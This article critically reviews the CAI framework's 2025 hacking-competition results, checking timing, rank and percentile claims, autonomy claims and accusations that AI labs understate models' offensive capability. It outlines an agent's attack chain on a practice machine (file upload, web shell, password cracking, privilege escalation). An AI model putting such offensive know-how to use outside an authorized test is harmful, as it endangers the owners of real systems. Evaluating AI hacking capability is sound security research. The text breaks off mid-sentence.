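# Víctor Mayoral-Vilches on CAI's results in hacking competitions against human teams

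## CAI and how hacking competitions work

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches is a roboticist and computer-security researcher who founded Alias Robotics in Vitoria-Gasteiz, Spain, and is its chief scientist. He leads the work on CAI (Cybersecurity AI), an open-source framework that connects language models to hacking tools and lets a person step in. In 2025 he and his colleagues entered CAI in five hacking competitions. That December, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues claimed in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) that contests built from separate puzzles "have become a solved game for well-engineered AI agents".

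He came to security from robotics. In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, his doctoral thesis at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) recalls that in 2014 he joined the group that started ROS 2, a set of open-source libraries that many engineers use to program robots. He and his brother David founded Alias Robotics, a firm wholly devoted to robot security, in 2017, according to CompassList's company profile *Alias Robotics*. Much of his early work there involved attacking robots to expose their weaknesses. InfoconDB's *Víctor Mayoral-Vilches* credits him with Akerbeltz, a ransomware program for industrial robots, and with a public database of robot vulnerabilities.

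Mayoral-Vilches began his doctoral research in 2020, intending to lay the technical basis for an AI that hacks robots better than any human. In the preface to his thesis, dated July 2025, he considers that aim largely met. He argues that because a robot contains many connected computers and programs, each with its own weak points, its owner is better off looking for those weak points as an attacker would than relying on defenses alone. Searching every robot by hand would take too long, so he wants machines to do it, using game theory to pick the target and machine learning to guide the attack. He also suggested adapting capture-the-flag contests to robots and using them as training material.

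One chapter covers PentestGPT, a tool Mayoral-Vilches built with Gelei Deng and others. Its language model proposed the next step of an attack, and a human tester typed the commands and reported the results back. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) report that PentestGPT placed 24th among 248 teams in a hacking contest. They regard the human tester as the bottleneck that CAI removed.

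### Flags, puzzles and opponents

A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a hacking competition in which teams look for hidden strings of text called flags. A flag usually has a fixed format, so teams recognize it on sight. Submitting it proves that a team has broken into a system or understood a file. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives much the same definition and lists the usual subjects, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

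Most contests follow one of two formats. In a jeopardy-style CTF, the organizers publish a set of separate puzzles, each worth points. They know that every puzzle has a solution, and opponents don't interfere with each other. In an attack/defense CTF, opposing teams receive identical machines. Each team has to find the flaws, fix them on its own machine and exploit them on its opponent's. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, studied AI agents in the attack/defense format, but all five of CAI's 2025 competitions were jeopardy-style.

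"Mortimer's Admin Utility 1", a puzzle from the October 2025 contest run by the industrial-security company Dragos, shows how little a jeopardy puzzle can require. Teams received a Windows program called danger.exe and an instruction to inspect it without running it. One hint read "This is way simpler than string theory." In computing, a string is a sequence of text characters, and the standard Linux command "strings" prints the readable text in a file. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) reproduce CAI's steps in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*. CAI checked the file type, then listed the readable text and kept only the lines containing the word "flag". This immediately revealed the answer, which was the phrase "danger zone static analysis" with digits in place of some letters. The puzzle was worth 400 of the contest's 20,500 points.

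The contest server recorded the solution 6 minutes and 38 seconds after CAI started. According to the logs, CAI ran the successful search 26 seconds in, then checked the file for text in other encodings, and a person had to submit the flag. The recorded time therefore includes both CAI's work and a person's. The paper also reports 4 minutes 42 seconds of "active analysis" and, a page later, a solution within "roughly ninety seconds", so its timings do not quite agree. The puzzle depended more on quick recognition than ingenuity, and a practiced human would probably have typed the same command.

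### Points, ranks and percentiles

A team's score is the sum of the points for the puzzles it has solved, sometimes with points deducted for hints. Teams with equal points are ranked by speed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe a tie between AI teams in which the one that captured its last flag earlier placed higher. When several teams solve nearly every puzzle, speed can therefore decide the top places.

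Ranks also change during a contest, so a team can report either its final rank or its peak rank, the best position it held at any moment. The peak is never worse than the final rank, and it favors teams that start fast, because slower teams or teams in other time zones may not have done much yet. At Dragos, CAI was first around the seventh hour and finished sixth. Its operators had stopped it halfway through, so it might have finished higher with more time, but its peak rank doesn't show that it would have stayed ahead.

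Then there is the size of the field. Many teams register for a contest and never solve anything, so organizers may count all registered teams or only the active ones, those with at least one solved puzzle. Suppose that 1,000 teams register, 400 of them solve something, and one team finishes 40th. The share of teams it has beaten is (N − r)/N, where N is the number of teams and r the rank:

| Field counted | Teams (N) | Teams beaten | Share beaten | Description |
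|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1,000 | 960 | 96% | top 4% |
| Active | 400 | 360 | 90% | top 10% |

The performance is the same in both rows. The active count is usually more informative, since beating a team that never took part proves nothing. It is still generous, because a team counts as active after solving a single easy puzzle, and the Dragos contest had an introductory one worth 100 points.

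A percentile rank means little without the number of teams behind it, and CAI's record includes an example. For one spring 2025 contest, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report 403 teams in the Dragos paper and 163 in the December one. The December paper lists CAI's peak rank in that contest as sixth, which would put it ahead of 96.3 percent of 163 teams. Yet Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give 97.8 as the lowest of CAI's five peak percentiles, so the percentile for this contest must be based on a different team count or a different rank.

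### How CAI works

CAI is not itself a language model. It is the software around one, and its basic unit is the agent: a model with instructions for a role, such as attacker or defender, and a set of tools it may use. Alias Robotics' *Architecture*, a page of the CAI documentation, sets out the cycle, which follows a published method called ReAct (reasoning and action):

1. A person gives the agent a goal, for instance a puzzle to solve.
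2. The language model reasons about the goal and requests a tool. The tool may run a Linux command, search the web, execute code or open a connection to another machine.
3. CAI runs the tool and returns the output to the model as text.
4. The model reads the output and chooses the next action. The cycle repeats until the agent judges that nothing remains to be done, or a person interrupts.
5. At any point the agent can hand the task over to another agent with a different specialty.

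The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call must include the relevant record of the work. This helps explain why, according to the December paper, the model reads an average of 13,953 tokens (word fragments) per call but writes only 125.

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) introduced the framework in an April paper, *CAI*, which follows one agent through a practice machine. The agent scanned the machine and found a file server that accepted anonymous visitors. Files placed there could be reached through the machine's website, so the agent uploaded a small script that let it run commands. It then searched the disk, found a user's password in scrambled form, and recovered the original with a list of common passwords. That user could run the programming language Python with administrator rights, which gave the agent full control and the last flag. These steps are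 all common, but with PentestGPT a person would have had to type each command and report the output to the model, whereas CAI's agent ran the commands and read the results itself.

CAI's design keeps a person involved, an arrangement usually called human-in-the-loop. The operator can press Ctrl+C to stop the agent, then correct it, suggest an idea or take over.

### alias1 and the authors' commercial interest

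CAI can run on several hundred language models. In the autumn 2025 contests, the team relied mainly on alias1, a model that Alias Robotics built for security work and lists as dating from October 2025. According to the company's *Alias1 Model*, it has more than 500 billion parameters, was trained on data that include CTF challenges and collections of known exploits, and does not refuse authorized security tasks as general-purpose models often do. On the company's own benchmark of 24 basic challenges, alias1 solved 15 (62.5 percent), behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 70.8 percent. A model trained on past CTF challenges may remember old puzzles, so live contests with new puzzles are better evidence of its ability than benchmarks built from old ones.

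Nor did alias1 work entirely alone. At Dragos the team occasionally combined it with other companies' models, and the December paper describes a mechanism for calling in a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, when alias1 is unsure of itself. The mechanism uses two signals. The first is perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model's own output was to it:

P = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens written and p(xᵢ) the probability that the model gave to each token, given those before it. A value of 1 means complete certainty, and in the session the authors plot the average was 1.21. Dividing log P by the logarithm of the vocabulary size turns it into a score, Hₚ, between 0 and 1. The second signal, H_c, comes from the model's stated confidence that it will solve the task, and is highest when that confidence is 50 percent. The authors combine the two as

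E = 1 / (α/Hₚ + β/H_c), typically with α = 0.7 and β = 0.3.

A combination of this kind stays low unless both signals are high. When E rises above a threshold, the stronger model takes over for a few calls, only two in the cheapest setting, before alias1 resumes. This is the sensible reading, but elsewhere in the same paper Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that the switch happens when E falls below the threshold, and they do not resolve the contradiction.

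They report a 98 percent cost reduction, from $5,940 to $119 per billion tokens, which they take to be about a month's use by one agent. The $119 excludes the price of alias1, which is available only with a CAI PRO subscription at €350 per user per month, according to Alias Robotics' sales page, *alias1*. Adding the subscription would roughly quadruple the monthly bill, but it would still be far below $5,940. CAI itself is free for research, but commercial users need a license, according to Alias Robotics' *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*.

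The December paper's seven authors all work for Alias Robotics, and the company's sales page for alias1 lists the Dragos and April papers among its selling points. They therefore have a commercial interest in strong contest results, but readers can check the ranks and points against the organizers' scoreboards, which the company does not control. The scoreboards do not show how much the operators helped the agent, so for that readers depend largely on the team's own account.

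### Automation and autonomy

How much people helped CAI matters because Mayoral-Vilches himself uses the word "autonomous" strictly. His June 2025 essay, *Cybersecurity AI: The Dangerous Gap Between Automation and Autonomy* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), borrows a distinction from robotics. An automated system carries out predefined tasks without human intervention, like a factory robot that repeats the same weld. An autonomous system perceives its surroundings, reasons under uncertainty and adapts to situations its designers never programmed. He worries that a company that buys an automated tool labelled "autonomous" may stop supervising it just when supervision matters most.

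He proposed six levels of automation, modeled on the scale for self-driving cars. At Level 0, a professional works without tools. At Level 1, the professional uses tools but makes every decision. PentestGPT, which plans while a human executes, is at Level 2. Level 3 systems carry out whole attack sequences but need people for unusual cases. Level 4 systems also suggest repairs and need only minimal intervention. He places CAI at this level as work in progress. Level 5 systems would need no human under any conditions, and none existed.

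His main example of overstatement was XBOW, an AI system that had reached the top of a leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. XBOW's makers advertised it as fully autonomous, but their security team reviewed its findings before submission. Mayoral-Vilches considered the reviewers part of the system. He wrote, "Required human clicks break the closed feedback loop", and placed any system that depends on them at Level 3 at most.

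In the April paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues take a similar view of CAI, stating that fully autonomous security systems "remain premature" and that effective work still needs human expertise and judgment. They had some evidence for this from a comparison on 54 practice exercises. CAI was much faster than the best human participants overall but slower at the hardest difficulty levels, taking 4 hours 47 minutes on exercises rated "insane" against the humans' 3 hours 5 minutes. Even so, they credit CAI with "full automation across all capabilities" in one of the paper's table captions.

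CAI's contest entries also fall short of autonomy by the June essay's standard. At Dragos, people fetched the puzzles, submitted the flags and gave hints described as "minimal". Submitting a flag is clerical work and doesn't reduce the agent's credit for a solution, but a hint can supply the main idea needed to solve a puzzle. The December paper nonetheless opens with "autonomous AI agents" defeating elite human teams, and in 2026 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues described CAI's agents as working "all without human intervention". The contest paper describes the Dragos operations more exactly, as automated "but not fully autonomous".

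## Spring 2025: the first contests on Hack The Box

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published CAI's first results against people in their April paper, which compared its times on 54 practice exercises with those of the fastest person on each. CAI needed about 31 hours in total and the humans 355, so they call it 11 times faster. They gave CAI one attempt per exercise and at most 100 calls to its language model. However, they report only the result from the best combination of model and agent design for each exercise, and operators could step in during a run.

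CAI's speed advantage varied widely by type of exercise and difficulty. In forensics, working out what happened on a computer from the traces left behind, CAI was 938 times faster than the humans. In cryptography it took about twice as long as they did, and it was also slower at taking over programs by corrupting their memory. It was 799 times faster on very easy exercises and about as fast as the humans on easy ones. It was slower at the hard and "insane" levels, but those results depend on very few exercises. The insane level has only one, and two exercises account for nearly all of CAI's time at the hard level.

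### First-blood times

Hack The Box, a company that runs a training platform for hackers, supplied 29 of the 54 exercises. Eighteen were puzzles, each with a single task. The other 11 were "machines", which Hack The Box describes in *What is a CTF?* as full virtual computers that players reach over a private network connection. Breaking into one usually takes several steps.

The human time for each of these exercises is the first blood, the time of the first person to solve it. CAI, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, beat the first blood on 15 of the 18 puzzles but on only one of the 11 machines.

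The authors add up the puzzle times and find CAI 346 times faster, with 41 minutes against almost ten days. Three puzzles produce nearly all of that gap. Hack The Box rates all three "very easy", yet Alien Cradle and Extraterrestrial Persistence each have a first blood of more than two days, and SpookyPass has one of almost five. CAI solved SpookyPass in 19 seconds. Together the three account for 816,120 of the 862,921 human seconds, or 95 percent. Removing them changes the result a great deal:

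| Exercises counted | Human time (hours) | CAI time (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 Hack The Box puzzles | 239.7 | 0.69 | 346 |
| The same, without the three | 13.0 | 0.65 | 20 |
| All 54 exercises | 355.0 | 31.3 | 11 |
| The same, without the three | 128.3 | 31.2 | 4.1 |
| Without the three and the robotics exercises | 44.3 | 31.1 | 1.4 |

The five days recorded for SpookyPass probably include time when nobody was trying to solve it, because a skilled hacker is unlikely to have needed that long. The first bloods of the other two puzzles differ by exactly 60 seconds, which suggests that someone submitted both answers together after the puzzles had been open for two days. In a thread on the company's forum, *First blood by HTB-Bot*, a user explains that a bot often takes the first blood when several puzzles come out at once or when a puzzle has already appeared in a contest. It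 is unknown whether that happened here. Recorded times can also be too short. One forensics puzzle has a first blood of ten seconds, which is barely enough time to read the question.

The median is a better guide because a few extreme times hardly affect it. On the median puzzle, CAI was still about 4.5 times faster than the first blood.

The human time listed for the robotics exercises in the last row of the table is 302,400 seconds. That is exactly three and a half days, which looks more like an estimate than a measurement. The paper's claim that CAI was 156 times cheaper than humans depends on the same doubtful hours, because the human cost is calculated at €45 an hour.

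On the machines, CAI took 27 hours and the first-blood players took 16. CAI was faster only on BigBang, a hard machine, which it solved in 5 hours 56 minutes against the first-blood player's 6 hours 16 minutes. It did especially badly on the five easy machines, where the first bloods all came within 42 minutes and CAI took at least 66 minutes each time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that people play the machines "much more competitively" than the puzzles, and that machines are therefore the more realistic test. The short first-blood times support this, since they suggest that players were racing each other.

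The authors also point out that copies of CAI could attack all the machines at once and finish within six hours, "much faster" than the humans' 16 hours. This comparison is unfair, because people can also work on different machines at the same time. Working in parallel, the first-blood players would have finished in 6 hours 16 minutes, 20 minutes behind CAI. Still, after a week on the platform, CAI ranked among the top 30 players in Spain and the top 500 worldwide, with a single researcher watching several copies at once.

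### AI vs Human, 14–16 March

Live contests avoid the first-blood problem because everyone receives the puzzles at the same time. The first one CAI entered was AI vs Human, a 48-hour event that Hack The Box ran with Palisade Research, a group that studies how well AI systems can hack. According to the listing on CTFtime, a calendar and ranking site for hacking contests, the puzzles covered only cryptography and reverse engineering and ranged from very easy to medium. In Palisade's account of the event, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) write that they chose puzzles an agent could solve on its own computer, without connecting to another machine, and aimed for a difficulty at which their own agent would solve about half of the 20.

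CAI solved 19 puzzles. It was the first team to solve ThreeKeys, four minutes ahead of a human team, and ranked sixth overall during the first three hours, after which its operators stopped it. CAI finished 20th overall and first among the AI teams, which earned it $750. Three other agents also solved 19 puzzles, but CAI captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team.

No AI team solved the remaining puzzle. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20, about one in eight of those that took part. CAI therefore finished directly behind the teams with perfect scores and ahead of every other team that solved 19 puzzles. One of Hack The Box's guesses about why the agents failed was that they read code without running it, but this doesn't fit CAI, which routinely runs commands and programs.

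The top human teams' perfect scores also contradict what Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues wrote in December, that AI teams in this contest solved 95 percent of the puzzles and "top human teams" solved 71 percent. Two of the seven agents in Palisade's table solved only 14 puzzles, or 70 percent. Petrov and Volkov found that the leading human teams kept pace with the agents. When asked how they did it, players said they had years of contest experience and already knew the standard techniques.

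Palisade counted 403 registered teams but only 158 active ones, so 20th place is in the top 5 percent of registered teams or the top 13 percent of active ones. Anthropic, which entered its Claude model in the same contest, gives a total of 161 teams. In the December paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give 163 and rank CAI 21st. Both totals are close to Palisade's active count, so the differences may come from scoreboards saved at different times.

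CAI placed first among a small group of AI teams. Palisade's table lists seven agents, two of them Palisade's own. Palisade had invited nine startups that build hacking agents, but none accepted, while CAI's team had asked to join.

### How much did CAI's own software add?

Palisade also entered Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, off the shelf with only a prompt telling it to solve CTF puzzles. Like CAI, it solved 19 puzzles, and it finished 21st, one place behind CAI. Petrov and Volkov report that CAI's team had spent about 500 hours developing its software. Another entrant, Imperturbable, spent 17 hours adjusting existing agents, including Claude Code, and also solved 19, finishing 33rd.

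Anthropic's own entry makes CAI's lead look even more fragile. The researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment and started Claude 32 minutes late, then left it to work on its own. Claude solved 19 puzzles and came 30th. Anthropic estimates that it would have placed 22nd, and first among the AI teams, if it had started on time. The estimate is rough, because CAI and Claude Code were 20th and 21st on Palisade's scoreboard, so a team in 22nd could not have been the first AI team. Still, a half-hour could matter a lot when so many agents had solved the same 19 puzzles.

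CAI itself was running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so all of these entries depended at least partly on Anthropic's models. On puzzles that an agent could solve on its own computer, the model probably mattered more than the software around it. In the December paper's abstract, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit CAI's results in all five 2025 contests to an architecture built on alias1, which obscures Claude's role. But they reported in April that the spring results came from Claude, and alias1's listed date is months later.

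Petrov and Volkov describe the contest as one for "fully autonomous" agents, but CAI's developers describe their entry as "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision. The developers do not list what the supervisors did, so readers cannot tell whether they helped with any of the 19 solutions.

### Cyber Apocalypse, 21–26 March

A week later, CAI entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger and harder contest that Hack The Box holds every year. The 2025 event drew 18,369 players in 8,129 teams. It had 62 challenges in 11 categories, with 77 flags in total because some challenges contained more than one.

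The team again ran CAI for only three hours. In that time it solved 20 challenges, captured 30 flags and reached 22nd place. Other teams could keep working for the rest of the five-day contest, and CAI finished 859th. Its early rank reflects a fast start, probably on the easier puzzles. We can't infer from either rank how many of the remaining 42 challenges CAI could have solved.

CAI finished in roughly the top 10 percent of registered teams, or the top 21 percent of the 3,994 teams that solved at least one challenge. Palisade's summary that the best AI "outperforms 90% humans" therefore depends on counting thousands of teams that solved nothing.

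CAI captured 30 flags in three hours, compared with 19 of the 20 available in AI vs Human. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see this as a "clear improvement", but CAI could not have captured 30 flags in the earlier contest. Measured in challenges, the increase was from 19 to 20. The two contests also used different puzzles, so even that increase is weak evidence that CAI itself had improved.

Cyber Apocalypse offers better evidence for the value of CAI's software. Palisade's Claude Code agent, which had nearly matched CAI the week before, solved only five challenges and finished 2,496th. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two-thirds of the challenges required a connection to an outside machine, which their setup was not designed to handle. CAI was designed to handle such connections, so some of those 500 hours had evidently gone into abilities that the first contest did not test. A better-prepared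 version of Claude Code might still have closed much of the gap.

### The one-hour estimate

Petrov and Volkov also used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate how difficult a task AI could handle. They borrowed a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, called the 50-percent time horizon. It works as follows:

1. For each challenge, take the time that people typically needed to solve it.
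2. Record whether AI solved it.
3. Fit a curve showing how the chance of an AI solution falls as the human time rises.
4. Read off the human time at which that chance is 50 percent.

The answer was about one hour. With only the top 1 percent of human teams as the reference, it was about 78 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. The human times measure working time much better than first-blood times do, because Hack The Box starts the clock when a participant first downloads the files or starts the challenge, so days when nobody tries the challenge do not count.

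In their abstract, Petrov and Volkov write that AI can "reliably" solve one-hour challenges, which is too strong for a 50% success rate. The one-hour estimate may also be too low for CAI. Palisade's three agents solved only five, three and two challenges, so most of the AI successes must have come from CAI. But CAI ran for just three hours, and any challenge it never reached would look like a failure.

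The estimate describes AI in March 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, retested a set of CTF challenges at RAND, an American research organization. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI assistance had almost never solved the harder ones. Claude Code with 2026 models solved every challenge in under an hour, with little guidance. The progress is obvious, although the two results are not directly comparable because the hour refers to the AI's working time.

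### Do AI companies understate their models?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue from these results that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other model makers play down how well their models can hack. They say the companies deliberately test models without the tools and agent software a real attacker would use, because low scores suit their commercial interests.

Tests without good tools can produce low scores, and Petrov and Volkov give two examples. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported a 5 percent success rate on buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, but a later project reached 100 percent by making simple changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of practice puzzles, the best reported score for the model GPT-4o rose from 40 to 92 percent after five weeks of work. Anthropic agrees that "naive" testing can underestimate a model, and found that Claude made its slowest progress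 in one contest when a researcher typed the puzzles into a chat window.

It is much harder to show that the companies underreport their models' abilities on purpose. Google, one of the accused companies, ran the project that raised Meta's 5 percent to 100 and published the higher figure. The main example given by Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors is OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI had written that the model "does not sufficiently advance real-world vulnerability exploitation capabilities to indicate medium risk". With CAI, it solved 14 of 23 exercises, which they regard as a direct contradiction. But only Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved any of the hard exercises, so all 14 were of medium difficulty or below. A model can solve such exercises without giving attackers much help against real systems. OpenAI had also warned that its test results were probably lower bounds. Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors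 read this as a hint of deliberate underreporting, though an honest tester would be expected to give the same warning.

The case against Anthropic is weaker still. Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors object to its reassurance that Claude did not yet match expert human hackers. That statement comes from Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), which also reports that Claude had advanced from the level of a high-school student to that of an undergraduate within a year. Anthropic had given Claude specialized attack tools and tested it on a simulated network of about 50 computers, where it reproduced an attack resembling a known theft of personal data. Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors accuse companies of avoiding this kind of test. Their own data also support Anthropic's statement about experts, since CAI, running on Claude, had lost to the fastest humans on 10 of 11 machines.

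Anthropic's later conduct does not look like concealment either. In July it published *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), written with the outside testing firm Pattern Labs. By August it had entered Claude in seven competitions and reported all the results, including those from two contests where Claude solved nothing. That month, Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reported that the company's testers worried that security professionals had not grasped how capable AI agents had become. Mayoral-Vilches had expressed much the same worry in April.

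By December, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues were criticizing Anthropic for reporting Claude Sonnet 4.5's CTF results without the agent's design, the amount of text processed or the cost, and for allowing up to 30 attempts at some challenges. The missing details would help anyone compare models. Extra attempts raise a score, however, so the second criticism suggests that the published results were too high, whereas in April the group had accused the companies of making them too low.

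## Autumn 2025: Dragos, Pointer Overflow and NeuroGrid

In both live contests that spring, the operators stopped CAI after three hours, so the results showed how fast it started but not how far it could get with more time. In the autumn they let it run for 24 hours in two contests and 43 in a third. They had also replaced Claude with alias1 as its main model.

### The Dragos contest, 29–31 October

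Dragos' 48-hour contest covered the security of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run industrial equipment. Most of the points were for analyzing evidence, such as recorded network traffic, system logs and suspicious programs. According to Dragos' *Another Record-Breaking Year*, nearly 2,000 players formed over 1,200 teams, so many teams must have had only one member.

CAI solved 32 challenges, scored 18,900 points and finished sixth. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count 34 challenges in total, and Dragos counts 33. The difference is probably "Kiddy Tags – 1", a 600-point puzzle that nobody solved. The only other challenge CAI failed to solve was "Moot Force", worth 1,000 points, which the top three teams solved.

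Dragos published scores for only the top five teams, so the evidence for CAI's sixth place comes from leaderboard snapshots that its developers saved. Their table lists the same top five as Dragos, in the same order, and the scores match once hint penalties are removed, so there is little reason to doubt CAI's placing.

### The 37 percent claim

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say CAI scored points 37 percent faster than the average of the top five human teams. They divided 10,000 points by the hours each team took to reach that score. CAI took 5.42 hours, or 1,846 points an hour, while the five teams averaged 1,347.

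The five human teams in this average scored at very different rates. Adamastor scored 1,789 points an hour, TugaPwners 1,714, OTóż.to 1,402 and Gr1dGuardi4ns 1,338, but hxteam only 491. Without hxteam, the average rises to 1,561 and CAI's advantage falls to 18 percent. Against Adamastor, the fastest human team, the advantage is 3 percent, or about ten minutes. Although hxteam was the slowest of the five by this measure, it finished second in the contest.

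The result also depends on the choice of 10,000 points as the finishing line:

| Points reached | CAI (hours) | Fastest human team (hours) | Average of the top five (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 3.45 | 1.65 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.42 | 5.59 | 9.28 |
| 15,000 | 8.57 | 9.28 | 22.25 |

At 5,000 points CAI was well behind, having taken more than twice as long as the fastest team. At 15,000 it was further ahead of the average than at 10,000, so the authors did not pick the most flattering line. Four of the top five teams needed roughly a full day to reach 15,000, probably in part because people have to sleep. (A second table in the paper gives the top-five average for 10,000 points as 6.43 hours, but the individual times average 9.28.)

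So CAI was about as fast as the best human teams over the first 10,000 points, after a slower start. That is impressive in a field of 1,200, but it doesn't support the December statement by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that CAI was "consistently solving challenges 37% faster than elite human teams". The 37% figure describes one milestone in one contest. In the Dragos paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also suggest that such agents could cut detection and response times for routine incidents by at least 30 to 40 percent, but the contest didn't measure those times.

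### Did the pause cost CAI places?

CAI took first place at hour 7 with 11,700 points, 800 ahead of its nearest rivals, and led by 1,600 an hour later. By hour 10 Gr1dGuardi4ns had passed it, 15,900 to 15,100. The operators held CAI back for a while, and at hour 13 its score had still not changed. It then resumed scoring, solved its last challenge at 20.3 hours, and stopped for good at hour 24.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the sixth-place finish to their research design. They chose to play for only 24 hours and to take every official hint, which they say "depressed CAI's final score". Elsewhere in the paper they give a different reason for stopping, which is that the remaining challenges seemed to need specialized knowledge or creative insight that the agent lacked.

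The second explanation fits the record better. Of the challenges CAI had not solved when it stopped, Moot Force was the only one that any team ever solved. CAI had already tried several approaches to it, with human help, and failed. Another day might still have been enough, since Gr1dGuardi4ns also had 18,900 points at hour 24 and gained its last 1,000 on the second day. But CAI had scored nothing for almost four hours before the pause, and it could not have reached the top three without solving Moot Force.

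Hint penalties probably dropped CAI from fourth place to sixth, by a very small margin. Dragos gave hints without penalty on the easier challenges and deducted one point for each hint on the two hardest levels. Adamastor and TugaPwners, in fourth and fifth, also solved 32 challenges and finished on exactly 18,900 points. CAI's published score of 18,900 leaves out its hint penalties, so its official score must have been slightly lower if it used any hints on the two hardest levels. Without the penalties, CAI would have tied with both teams, and the usual tie-break on speed would have put it fourth because it reached 18,900 first.

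CAI might not have solved 32 challenges without hints. The hint about string theory nearly gave away the answer to Mortimer's Admin Utility 1. Each hint took a point or less off a team's score, which was little for the help it gave, and most human teams could have used the hints on the same terms. Dragos staff also answered hundreds of requests for help in private messages.

CAI had help from its own operators too. *Dragos OT CTF 2025*, a page on Alias Robotics' website, says CAI ran in "fully automated mode" but also mentions "minimal Human-In-The-Loop intervention". The paper attributes CAI's slow first hour to the operators' manual work, when there were many short challenges to fetch and submit. That is a reasonable explanation for the delay, but the paper doesn't count the operators' hints or say which solutions depended on them. Alias Robotics also puts the cost of the 24-hour run at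 €1.44, which cannot include the alias1 subscription, since that costs about €12 a day.

### Pointer Overflow, 4–6 November

Less than a week later, CAI joined Pointer Overflow, a contest that had been open since 14 September. The organizers described it on CTFtime as "designed for beginners and learners", though they meant the hardest puzzles to be extremely difficult. First prize was $200.

CAI entered on day 51 of 64 and solved 44 of the 80 challenges in its first 8.5 hours. It finished 21st among 635 teams, after peaking at 14th, with 58 challenges solved and 11,500 of the 16,000 available points. It ran for about 24 hours in total, in blocks spread over 60 hours.

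Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues project that CAI would have reached all 16,000 points after about 80 hours of clock time, "compared to the 31–54 days required by human teams". This comparison is unfair to the humans because the organizers released ten challenges a week for eight weeks. On that schedule, the last ten appeared around 2 November, so no human team could have finished much earlier than that. CAI joined two days later, when all 80 challenges were already available.

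The claim that CAI was 17 times faster than the leaders has a similar flaw. It compares CAI's first 8.5 hours, when every easy puzzle was still available, with the leaders' last day, when they gained points slowly because they already had at least 93 percent of them.

CAI slowed down as well. It scored 8,700 points in its first 30 hours and 2,800 in the next 30. The 80-hour projection roughly continues its average pace:

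60 hours × 16,000 / 11,500 ≈ 83 hours

At the pace of the second 30 hours, CAI would have needed another 48 hours to earn the remaining 4,500 points, for a total of 108. That would hold only if it could solve all 22 unsolved challenges, and at Dragos it had got stuck on the last two. The operators could have tested the projection, because the contest stayed open for more than nine days after they stopped.

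Their more useful lesson from the contest was that CAI needed to keep working for longer. Before the next contest, they improved how it recovered from errors and saved its progress during long runs.

### NeuroGrid, 20–23 November

NeuroGrid was CAI's only outright win of the year. Hack The Box ran it as two separate events with the same 36 challenges, one for AI agents and one for people, so CAI beat only other AI teams. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve describes playing alone in the human-only event and finishing in the top four.

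According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, CAI won NeuroGrid after solving 15 challenges in the first hour and taking the lead for good at hour 6. It finished with 41 of 45 flags (some challenges had several) and 33,917 points, 1,925 more than the runner-up. They count 155 teams, while Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, published in March 2026, counts 156 registered AI teams, of which 120 attempted a challenge and 87 completed at least one.

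The authors attribute the win to endurance, contrasting CAI's "787 pts/hour average velocity" with its rivals' late slump. One rival, 0ca, fell from 834 points an hour in the first 12 hours to 163 in the last 24, a drop of 80 percent. But 787 is CAI's average over the whole run. CAI scored about 3,470 points an hour up to hour 6 and about 350 after that, a drop of 90 percent. The two drops cover different periods, and CAI had fewer challenges left to score on, but its lead came mainly from the opening hours.

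Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues repeatedly mention a "$50,000" top prize, but 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes $50,000 in AI credits for the top three teams. These credits pay for the use of AI models and are not cash. 0ca's wording suggests that the three teams shared the total, in which case CAI won less than $50,000. 0ca's account is more specific but not official, and Hack The Box's report doesn't mention a prize.

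### AI teams against human teams

Hack The Box used the two events to compare 120 AI teams with 958 human teams, counting only those that attempted at least one challenge. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

The report doesn't name that AI team, but it was almost certainly CAI. CAI came first and missed four flags. 0ca lists three challenges that no AI team solved, two on exploiting memory errors to take over programs and one on blockchain. The top human team solved all three. These challenges account for at least three of CAI's missing flags. If the fourth flag belonged to another challenge, CAI completed exactly 32 challenges.

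Further down the rankings, the AI teams did better than the humans. For each challenge, Hack The Box divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human teams that did, then averaged these ratios over all the challenges. It repeated this for the stronger teams on each side:

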